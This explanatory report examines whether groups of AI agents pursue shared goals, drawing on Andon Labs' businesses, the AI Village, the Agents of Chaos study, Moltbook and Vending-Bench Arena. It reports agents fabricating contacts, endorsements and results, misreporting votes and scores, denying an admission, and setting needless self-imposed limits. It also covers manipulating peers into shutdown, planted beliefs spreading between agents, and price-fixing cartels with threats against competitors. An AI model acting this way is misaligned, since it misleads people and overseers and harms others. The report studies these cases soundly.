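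Vendo still lost track of several parallel orders. It recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference. By contrast, the vending machine at Anthropic had improved so much by June 2026 that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted humans could do much better.

### The store in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses, a store called Andon Market in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs the store, and Mona, built on Google's Gemini, runs the café. Petersson told Lichtenberg that each business has a lead agent and sub-agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent is therefore an orchestrator, whereas Seymour mainly supervised an agent that already ran the shop. People do the physical work,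 and Andon Labs formally employs those at the store.

Andon Labs has since opened its platform, Pion, to other companies. On Pion, a person sets the strategy and a lead agent called Andonos passes tasks to other models, which can use email, telephones and bank accounts. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* that the projects were still losing money in September.

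Published accounts of the store and café attribute almost every decision to Luna or Mona and contain little about what the sub-agents wrote to each other. These accounts are therefore much weaker evidence about group goals than the exchanges between Claudius and Seymour, even though the store and café may involve more agents.

Luna's assigned goal was again to make a profit. Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and a three-year lease, and it chose the brand, stock, prices and staff. In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders said this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. According to Slashdot, a clerk told a reporter that he felt almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. He also called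 Luna a decent manager.

In August, newspapers reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the details suggest that the agent played a smaller role. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Human steering and Luna's memory lapse can explain the case without assuming that Luna had any goal beyond the one it was assigned.

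In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the store except to market Andon Labs. The company benefits from attention, and most accounts of its agents' behaviour depend on what it chooses to release. The reported losses are easier to trust, because screens in the store show its sales to the dollar and a profit would make better publicity.

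Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Mona arranged electricity, permits and staff, but within about a month had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 of food and drink. The café was still not making a profit in November. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

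Some of the money went on supplies that the café could not use. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) lists 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. Andon Labs says that Mona forgets earlier orders because they drop out of the text the model can see. Mona often emailed suppliers under the subject line "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel orders, which suggests that it over-ordered by mistake rather than from a wish to hoard.

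## The AI Village: months of open-ended work by a group of agents

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents work together on goals such as raising money for charity. AI Digest, a research initiative that follows what AI can do, has run it since April 2025. Anyone can read the agents' group chat, memories and reasoning, so outsiders can learn far more about how these agents interact than about how the agents behind Andon Labs' store and café do. Nearly every agent in the Village runs on a different model, whereas Claudius and Seymour ran on the same one. The variety of models makes it easier to separate one model's habits from the behavior of the group as a whole.

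### How the Village runs

Each agent has its own computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in the group chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that before every action the agent receives a description of its situation, its own memory and the latest events. It then chooses one action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, the scaffold prompts it to write down what it wants to remember, and it starts afresh from those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so a mistaken note can remain after the work it came from has ended.

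The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025. In that time, the Village grew from four agents working two hours each weekday to 11 working four hours. At first, viewers could write in the chat, where they helped, distracted and sometimes trolled the agents. The organisers closed the chat to the public in summer 2025 and afterwards seldom intervened except to announce goals.

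The scaffold is almost the same for every agent, so if two agents behave differently, the cause is probably the model or what each agent has written in its memory.

### What the agents achieved

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it. In 38 days the agents raised $1,984, according to AI Digest, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 brought in most of it. They then had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people, and 23 people came to the celebration in a San Francisco park in June 2025. In a later competition they sold about $200 of their own merchandise. When each agent had to start a blog, the most successful blog gained 98 subscribers in a week.

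People contributed a good deal to these results. The agents had spent weeks looking for a venue when an organiser told them to stop and pick a park. A volunteer ran the event on the day, and the Village's donors and customers were often its viewers.

The agents' most ambitious project was an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They needed 126 responses, which would have given only seven people for each of the 18 conditions, and collected 39 in two weeks. The survey also never assigned anyone to a condition, so there was no control condition and nothing to compare. It asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which was meant to decide the assignment, but AI Digest records that the agents had not built that step and discovered this only when they exported the data. AI Digest's *Research Robots* notes that Claude Opus 4.1 had written the survey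 and apparently forgot the conditions. None of the five other agents in the Village at the time noticed the problem in time to fix it.

### A contact list that never existed

The best-known incident happened while four of the agents were preparing the event in the park: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The task of finding a venue had gone to o3, which had already made up a budget and a telephone. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 then mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

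All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and got the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet 3.7 did much the same and added three venues. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a log that a Claude model compiled, also records that o3 reported checksums (digital fingerprints) for files that didn't exist. An organiser finally told the agents that one of them had probably invented the sign-ups and that all four had then recorded them in memory.

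Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours, or at least 32 agent-hours in total. The group worked two hours a day, so each agent lost more than four days of work.

The invented list probably began with a habit of o3's. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3 fills gaps with plausible placeholder data and later forgets that it made the data up. This may happen because o3 shortens its notes, which can drop the warning that the data is made up. The other agents tended to take statements at face value and save them. From then on, each agent saw the list mentioned in its own memory, in the chat and in the name of a real file. An agent that asked the other three would have found that they all remembered the list, but their memories came from the same source.

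The agents searched for the list so that they could invite people to the event, which was their assigned goal. They falsely believed that a list of 93 interested people existed, so looking for it was sensible, and they stopped once they accepted that it never had. Someone who saw only the search might think it was a group goal, because nobody had assigned it, every member joined in, and two agents tried to rebuild the list when the search failed.

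That autumn, the agents' agreement with one another again led them to misstate facts. The organisers had asked them to reduce global poverty, and the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International declined to use it, in separate messages to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal proved Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. In later emails to other organisations, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Opus 4.1 had both Sonnet 4.5's claim and its own correct note of the refusal in its memory.

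The Village's next project provides a rough comparison. The agents promoted a word game, and this time no colleague had supplied a false endorsement. After five to ten emails, most of the Claude agents were inventing endorsements anyway, including testimonials from teachers. The models exaggerated with or without a shared rumour, so the group had more influence on which false claim they made than on whether they made one.

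A confident agent can also talk others out of a true belief. In March 2026 the organisers had the agents build a game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped message, but some agents still began to doubt the record, and the one that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

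The group can also correct a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro had long been convinced that an adversary controlled its computer, and in June 2026 the organisers asked all the agents to help it. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini gave up the belief the same afternoon, after running basic network tests that disproved it. Like the purchasing procedures in Project Vend, the tests brought in facts from outside the conversation.

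### Habits of single models

The agents often drifted from their assigned goals, but mostly in different directions. For weeks o3 ignored the goals and worked on spreadsheets, one of them 856 rows long according to AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*. GPT-5, also from OpenAI, did something similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misclicks on broken software and published a plea for help as a trapped AI. The Claude agents kept working but overstated their results. For instance, Opus 4 said it had completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction.

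o3 also tended to put itself in charge. During preparations for the event, viewers urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether it should remain leader. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Sonnet 3.7 looked at the votes and found nine of 13 against o3, which then stepped down. One can describe this as a single agent seeking power, although Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie. The other agents were divided about it. In an earlier vote among themselves, Sonnet 3.7 had supported o3, Opus 4 had opposed it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session.

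Over two weeks in autumn 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. The organisers then told all the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

These emails led the organisers to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought for signs of deliberate lying. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, and it may not fully reflect what drives the action. In 64 cases, or about one per 1,700 summaries, an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that didn't exist. The true number of deliberate fabrications could be higher, because a summary can omit a stated intention and an agent can deceive without stating one. The agents stated no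 intention to fabricate when they wrote the inflated emails about Heifer.

The review also shows that casual observation can miss cases. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the team had not noticed a single case of this kind, but the systematic search found 64. Nobody has published a similar search of the Village's records for goals that several agents shared.

### The larger Village of 2026

Newer models kept to their tasks for longer. Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon its goals to work on spreadsheets the way o3 did. When the agents built a digital museum, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18 exhibits and Sonnet 3.7 completed eight. By late August 2026 the main Village had 27 agents, each running a different model, and another 11 worked in a separate village that the public could join. The organisers usually split the main group into two chat rooms, one for the strongest model from each leading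 developer and one for the rest.

These agents regularly divide work among themselves without being told to. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post in which the organisers compare the Village with the OpenAI test agents of July 2026, reports that some models appoint themselves leader. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, does so most. It is not one of the strongest models, and it is the one the organisers most often caught misleading other agents.

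Agents can also form subgroups. In January 2026 the assigned goal was to elect a leader, but all the agents running on OpenAI's GPT models, and only those agents, left to run an infrastructure team for the election. This may be the Village's clearest case of agents choosing a joint task that the organisers had not set. However, correlated behaviour is a likely explanation because the agents that left shared a developer, and their work still supported the election.

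Earlier agents worked together almost by default, even in competitions, but the 2026 agents vary more. For example, when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to impose an invented performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along. The organisers say they don't yet know why agents sometimes agree to collaborate and sometimes compete.

In one 2026 project, the agents tested whether dividing work helps. They compared code review by one agent, by a loosely organised pair, and by a team with separate roles for proposing, doubting, combining and verifying. AI Digest reports that every arrangement scored 525 out of 550 because the tasks were too easy. On a harder task, the team's proposer spoiled the comparison by posting its ideas in the public chat, where the pair could read them.

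As in Anthropic's experiments, specific requests work better than open-ended cooperation. In November 2026 the agents compiled a census of AI agents. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile written by a Claude model, DeepSeek-V3.2 usefully checked a batch of 40 rows but also filled the chat with status messages. Two other agents asked it to stop, and it posted eight more after the second request.

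Some projects outlast the goals that produced them. Agents have written onboarding guides for models that had not yet arrived, and Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" with 44,363 rooms of records and reflections, many of them inaccurate. New members could learn a group's aim from such files, but the agents rarely use them. Kozobarich finds that the agents don't point newcomers to the guides and have to relearn lessons they have already written down.

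The organisers have also tried much longer assignments. From 6 July to 6 November 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. It began awarding itself points for the quality of those relationships. Three other agents repeatedly warned against this, and each time it apologised and kept awarding itself points. Its score fell from 98 to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had reported comments that were never posted. In this case, the other agents steered DeepSeek-V3.2 back towards its assignment.

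### The five signs

The agents were given goals that changed on a schedule, which explains most of what they did together. Weeks when they could do as they liked are more informative about whether they pursue goals of their own. In a free period in August 2025, they worked together on a "Global Data Mosaic", which grew out of a brainstorm about what they might ask people to do for them in the physical world. One agent suggested a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes the others had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones. They then tried for two days to share a working form but failed. In another free period that October, they worked separately on generative art, a news digest and a bot that fetched NASA's picture of the day.

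Nobody assigned the Mosaic in that form, and the whole group worked on it. But AI Digest doesn't mention it again in its short summaries of the goals that followed, which suggests the agents dropped it when the next instruction arrived. That makes it weak evidence that the group had a goal of its own.

An older project survived into a new assignment in November 2025. The agents were now supposed to write blogs, but Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, found that the Village was spending most of its time repairing the automatic tests for o3's poverty software. GPT-5 had not published a post for ten days. This case comes closest to agents giving up their own task for a common one. According to a reply to Davis in the project's online forum, o3 had been following its own interest and had somehow drawn the others in. On that account, the project was one agent's unfinished work, which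 the others were willing to help with. Opus 4.5, which joined during the repairs, wrote about them but concentrated on its blog and its readers, so it did not adopt the supposed common goal.

The organisers say they have not seen agents leave their stated goals to pursue something for the collective, but that further inspection might find it. Their statement is some evidence, because they were looking for resemblances between the Village and the OpenAI agents and reported many others. But they have far more records than they can read, which is partly why they released the data to researchers in June 2026.

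Newcomers pick up the group's habits. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days of a fundraiser and was soon flooding agents' message boards and then waiting around, as the others did. The other agents run on different models, so a shared origin can't easily explain the similarity. But Kimi K2.6 could read the chat, and imitation would be enough to explain it.

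The published reports also don't describe the group getting around a barrier to keep pursuing an aim of its own. The organisers now require agents to get approval before contacting people. A group that wanted to reach the public for its own purposes should have tested that rule. Instead, some agents on GPT-5.6 set themselves stricter limits than the organisers had. One filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach other agents.

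An agent's model predicts fairly well how it will depart from its task, and assuming that the group has a goal of its own improves the prediction very little. But the Village normally runs only one instance of each model, with one memory, so habits that seem to come from the model may partly come from that agent's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded interface errors in its notes, which led it to expect more of them, and a fresh copy might have developed differently. The organisers did run a second Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence, but that is weak evidence that the two copies had the same habits.

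The result may also not carry over to agents in training. None of the Village's agents resorted to desperate measures, even when given a hopeless task such as ending poverty. The organisers suggest this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for success, and the agents probably know it.

### One agent against the whole Village

Tekofsky also reports a few experiments in which a single agent, working alone on a goal from the Village, was typically about as effective as the whole group. If the agents combined their efforts well, the group should have achieved more than one agent, since it had several times as much computing. Fan and colleagues' ratio adjusts for the extra computing, and a group that only matches one agent scores at most 1 on it. One agent's abilities would then be enough to explain what the Village achieved.

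Equal results could also come from gains and losses that cancel out. Working together clearly hurt the agents on the contact list. Sharing a chat helped them when they competed to complete as many games as possible, because some agents announced which games they were winning, and those that copied them scored higher than they would have alone. In repeats without a shared chat, the agents stayed with whatever game they had found first.

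The comparison is weak evidence. Tekofsky doesn't give the number of runs or the goals, or explain how the organisers judged effectiveness. The comparison also measures only progress on assigned goals, so it can't rule out that the group was pursuing something else. Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show what can happen but not how often.

A repeat of the charity goal shows how much a single run can mislead. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that much more capable agents raised only $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, but by 2026 they could no longer talk to the agents, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs. If public interest can affect the amount raised more than a year of progress in the models does, it could easily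 hide a difference between one agent and a team.

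## Agents among people: the Agents of Chaos study and Moltbook

The AI Village stopped letting viewers write in the agents' chat after its first months. In two other deployments, both from early 2026, people could prompt the agents throughout, so an aim an agent expressed may have come from a person. One was Agents of Chaos, a laboratory study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The other was Moltbook, a social network for agents that became famous for posts about AI religions and the end of humanity.

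### Six agents and 20 researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, memory files and a computer's command line. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks in February, 20 researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, a chat service, and looked for weaknesses. The paper presents 11 main case studies and five failed attempts to break the agents. Like the events in the AI Village, these cases show what can happen, but not how often.

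OpenClaw agents can act without a message from a person. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist, and the agent can also schedule tasks for itself. The agents in the study rarely used either tool on their own initiative, though a group with a goal of its own would have had a use for them. People started most of the agents' actions, and Ash kept asking for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. Bugs stopped many scheduled tasks from running at first, but according to Shapira and colleagues, the agents showed no more initiative after an update fixed the bugs.

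### The message loop

The case that looks most like a joint project began when a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each of the other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The instruction had no stopping condition, and the opening question was about how agents coordinate. The agents then designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a skill, a file of instructions that agents can reuse. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had "defined and worked towards new goals".

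Nobody had asked the agents for a protocol, but it is an obvious answer to the opening question, and the order to keep replying explains why they continued. Persistence would be better evidence of a goal, but the paper's account of how long the exchange lasted has changed. The first version, from 23 February, reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The current version reports that it lasted about an hour before the agents themselves cancelled the scheduled tasks that kept it going.

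The researchers designed this test after an earlier scare, in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other and their owner shut Flux down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. In another attempt to start a loop, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare the two. It cleared up the confusion after about six minutes. Anyone reading only the messages could have mistaken Flux for two agents cooperating.

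### Passing things on

Some practices did move from agent to agent. In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added special days on which Ash was to behave in certain ways. On one of these days, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash refused about half of the requests to follow the document, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied.

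These actions served the researcher's aim. But Ash also gave other agents the link and explained the rules to them, with no instruction to do so from the researcher or in the document. This could have spread the rules through the group, although the case study describes no agent that adopted them. Ash was answering questions about the constitution, so ordinary helpfulness is enough to explain this behavior.

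In another case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, described an invented emergency that included accusations against a named person, and told Ash to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list. A person had ordered this campaign, though to the recipients it looked like the agent's own. Doug's lesson to Mira on downloading research papers also began with a human instruction, since the researchers had prompted Doug to teach it. The two agents did cooperate during the lesson to work out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine.

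Doug and Mira also received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim and treated their agreement with each other as extra confirmation, but both had checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor was said to control. They ran on the same model and made the same mistake, much like Claudius and Seymour in Anthropic's shop.

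The best candidate for unprompted cooperation occurred during a failed attack, when a researcher tried to see the agents' configuration files. Without being told to, agents shared what they knew about suspicious requests and acted on it. Each agent already had reason to protect its owner's files, so the cooperation can be explained without a separate group goal.

Ash also posted on Moltbook, where it wrote that "Nuclear options work" after wiping its own email set-up to protect a secret. The secret was still in the online mailbox. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The laboratory's traces show that Ash's owner had asked it to post about its day, and that a researcher had pressed it to delete the secret and had approved the reset. Readers of Moltbook seldom have such traces, and without them this might have looked like an agent boasting of drastic action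 and a community policing its members.

### Religions and manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum much like Reddit, where only agents were supposed to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Some accounts soon announced a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and shedding shells. Others published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete or claimed to be inventing a secret language.

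Some researchers thought the agents were forming a society. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) concludes that 27,269 agents "spontaneously develop the same social institutions that human societies build" within three to five days. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) finds several clusters of posts with religious vocabulary and describes the "rapid codification of a platform religion". *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is more doubtful and raises the possibility that the agents were only performing social life.

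The evidence for institutions in *Agents in the Wild* consists largely of counts of how often posts mention subjects such as governance or trade, which do not establish that the agents had institutions. The main Crustafarian community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts. Only 0.47% of all posts were anti-human, while 9.92% were pro-human, so the anti-human manifestos did not express a common view, whoever wrote them.

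### How people shaped the posts

People could write posts themselves. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million registered agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

Owners also shape their agents through configuration files, which set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). Agents can even be instructed to take initiative. In an experiment described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one instruction file stated that the agent had "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook and should start conversations without waiting for a person.

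Researchers disagree about how closely agents resemble their owners. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found an overlap of only 1.9% between owners' and agents' descriptions of themselves, and concluded that agents rarely take on their owner's identity. Both findings can be true, because a small overlap may still be larger than the overlap with a stranger. An owner can also tell an agent to write a post that shares none of the owner's vocabulary.

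### The timing test

Li tried to detect human steering from the times at which agents posted. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classes as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear.

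Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six well-known themes. The platform had gone offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners had to log their agents in again. Li also compared each theme's share of posts before and after this shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Share before the shutdown divided by share after |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 |
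| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88 |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48 |
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear | 7.22 |
| "My human" (agents on their owners) | Not classified | 3.93 |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55 |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the test has serious weaknesses. Li had no posts of known origin to check the test against, and 82% of the agents had posted too little to classify.

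Irregular timing can have other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, during the period Li studied, Moltbook changed the interval between agents' check-ins from four hours to 30 minutes. Suppose an agent posted at every check-in, with ten gaps of 240 minutes and then 40 gaps of 30 minutes. Its average gap would be 72 minutes and the standard deviation 84, giving a CoV of about 1.17. Li's test would class this agent as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

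Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 had irregular gaps between posts, but the typical gap was under four minutes and often under one. They take such bursts as a sign of automatic scripts. That doesn't rule out human steering, since a person may have written and started the script.

The shutdown doesn't establish whether people were writing the posts either. Use of the phrase "my human" fell more sharply than mentions of Crustafarianism, but Li attributes the phrase to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, so its fall isn't evidence of human authorship. Li also gives two accounts of who returned first. In one, irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors in the first six hours. In the other, the heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people did.

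Studies also disagree about whether there were bot farms, in which one person runs many accounts. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments collected up to 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. However, the comments were more varied than Li expected from one person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every owner's X account controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the accounts they examined had neither a profile picture nor a description.

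### The platform's own instructions

Each agent that joined Moltbook received instructions from the platform to fetch a checklist from its server at every check-in and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to identify six changes to them, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change. Their data cover 1.3 million posts over 40 days.

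Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. The checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. An earlier file had recommended upvoting, but not as a checklist step, and agents had largely ignored the recommendation.

The fall in posts is weaker evidence than it seems, because posts had more than doubled after another change on 25 February and, even after the fall, were still more numerous than in the week before that surge. Still, the results suggest that much of the activity followed an assignment from the platform. Some features, such as the agents' flattering tone, stayed the same through all six changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the underlying models, which would make them examples of correlated behaviour.

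### Influence and shared norms

If the agents were forming a society, they should also have influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by comparing successive groups of an agent's posts. If votes influenced what agents wrote, an agent's later posts should have moved towards the subjects of its most upvoted earlier ones. They moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. An agent's later posts also moved no closer to a post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

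The most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the platform which users were influential, the agents did not agree and relied on invented references. But these tests measure the average agent and could miss a small group with a common aim.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze the first month's activity of 148,000 agents and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They grouped similar posts within 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group showed a norm. The model found at least one norm in 130 of the communities (68.8%). Agents also objected when automated posts for trading a token flooded the site. Of the 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints. Agents tended to write more after their most upvoted post.

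Recurring posts are weak evidence of a norm, because correlated behaviour could also produce them. The finding on votes has another possible explanation too. If an agent's most popular post comes early, most of its posts will come later whether or not the votes encouraged it to keep posting. Feng and colleagues mainly measure how much agents post, while Li and colleagues measure what agents post about, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

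The complaints are better evidence that agents reacted to one another, but they did little to establish a lasting rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that agents enforced norms and counted only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Cryptocurrency posts in the largest community fell by 83% after Moltbook's instructions banned them there on 14 February, but by the week after 25 February they again made up 53% of that community's posts.

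The studies all found shallow exchanges. Estimates of how often agents returned each other's comments range from 1.1% to 3.3%, compared with at least 20% on the human networks used as a baseline. Few agents stayed active long enough to maintain a norm. Of those that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had stopped by the end of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied.

### From stated aims to action

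A post that declares a collective aim is weak evidence that any group pursues it, unless someone has checked who caused the post and whether agents later acted on it. Researchers have partly checked both for Crustafarianism. Li studied the religion's origin, and *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it spread. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, and fewer than ten posts containing an instruction to install it came from other agents. The paper concludes that the religion probably never spread successfully.

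Ideas can spread between agents under other conditions. Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents share a coding project and gave one of them a belief to pass on. Another model had refined the wording over many rounds to help the belief spread. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the belief that whales deserve protection and started a project on whale sounds. Belief in the supremacy of AI spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

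The refined messages often drifted towards themes of consciousness, persistence and "resonance", whatever belief they expressed. Models may associate these themes with spreading ideas, which could help explain why so many Moltbook posts sounded alike.

In one run with the belief in AI supremacy, agents abandoned their assigned work to pursue that aim and recorded their membership of a "sovereign network" in their memory files. Giving up one's own task for a common aim is one of the five signs of a system-level goal, and here the agents did act on what they said. But the researchers had planted the aim, and an observer who could not see the first agent's prompt could not have known that.

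## Price agreements between competing shop agents

Shop agents in simulated markets have repeatedly agreed with competitors to keep prices high, although nobody told them to cooperate. This looks more like a group goal than most of what agents did in the AI Village or on Moltbook, because the shop agents name a target price, change their own prices to reach it and threaten competitors that charge less. A simpler explanation than a group goal is that each agent expects to earn more by colluding.

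### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Andon Labs tests models in two versions of a simulated vending business. In the single-player version, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes, one agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and pays daily fees. It starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

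Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents in the July 2026 round knew their competitors were AIs but did not know which model ran which machine, because they all went by human names. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a slightly lower price can win most sales.

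The agents' assigned goal is to beat each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes the prompt from one round. Each agent had to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' profits. After a year, only the most profitable agents would continue operating: "The others will be shut down." The quoted prompt neither suggests nor forbids price agreements.

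Agents can report unfair behaviour to the simulation's management. In July, every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

### Results from February to July 2026

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a price agreement, according to a summary by Claude World, a site for users of Anthropic's coding agent. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

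An early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale supplier, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic reports that the competing models in that test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, did nothing similar.

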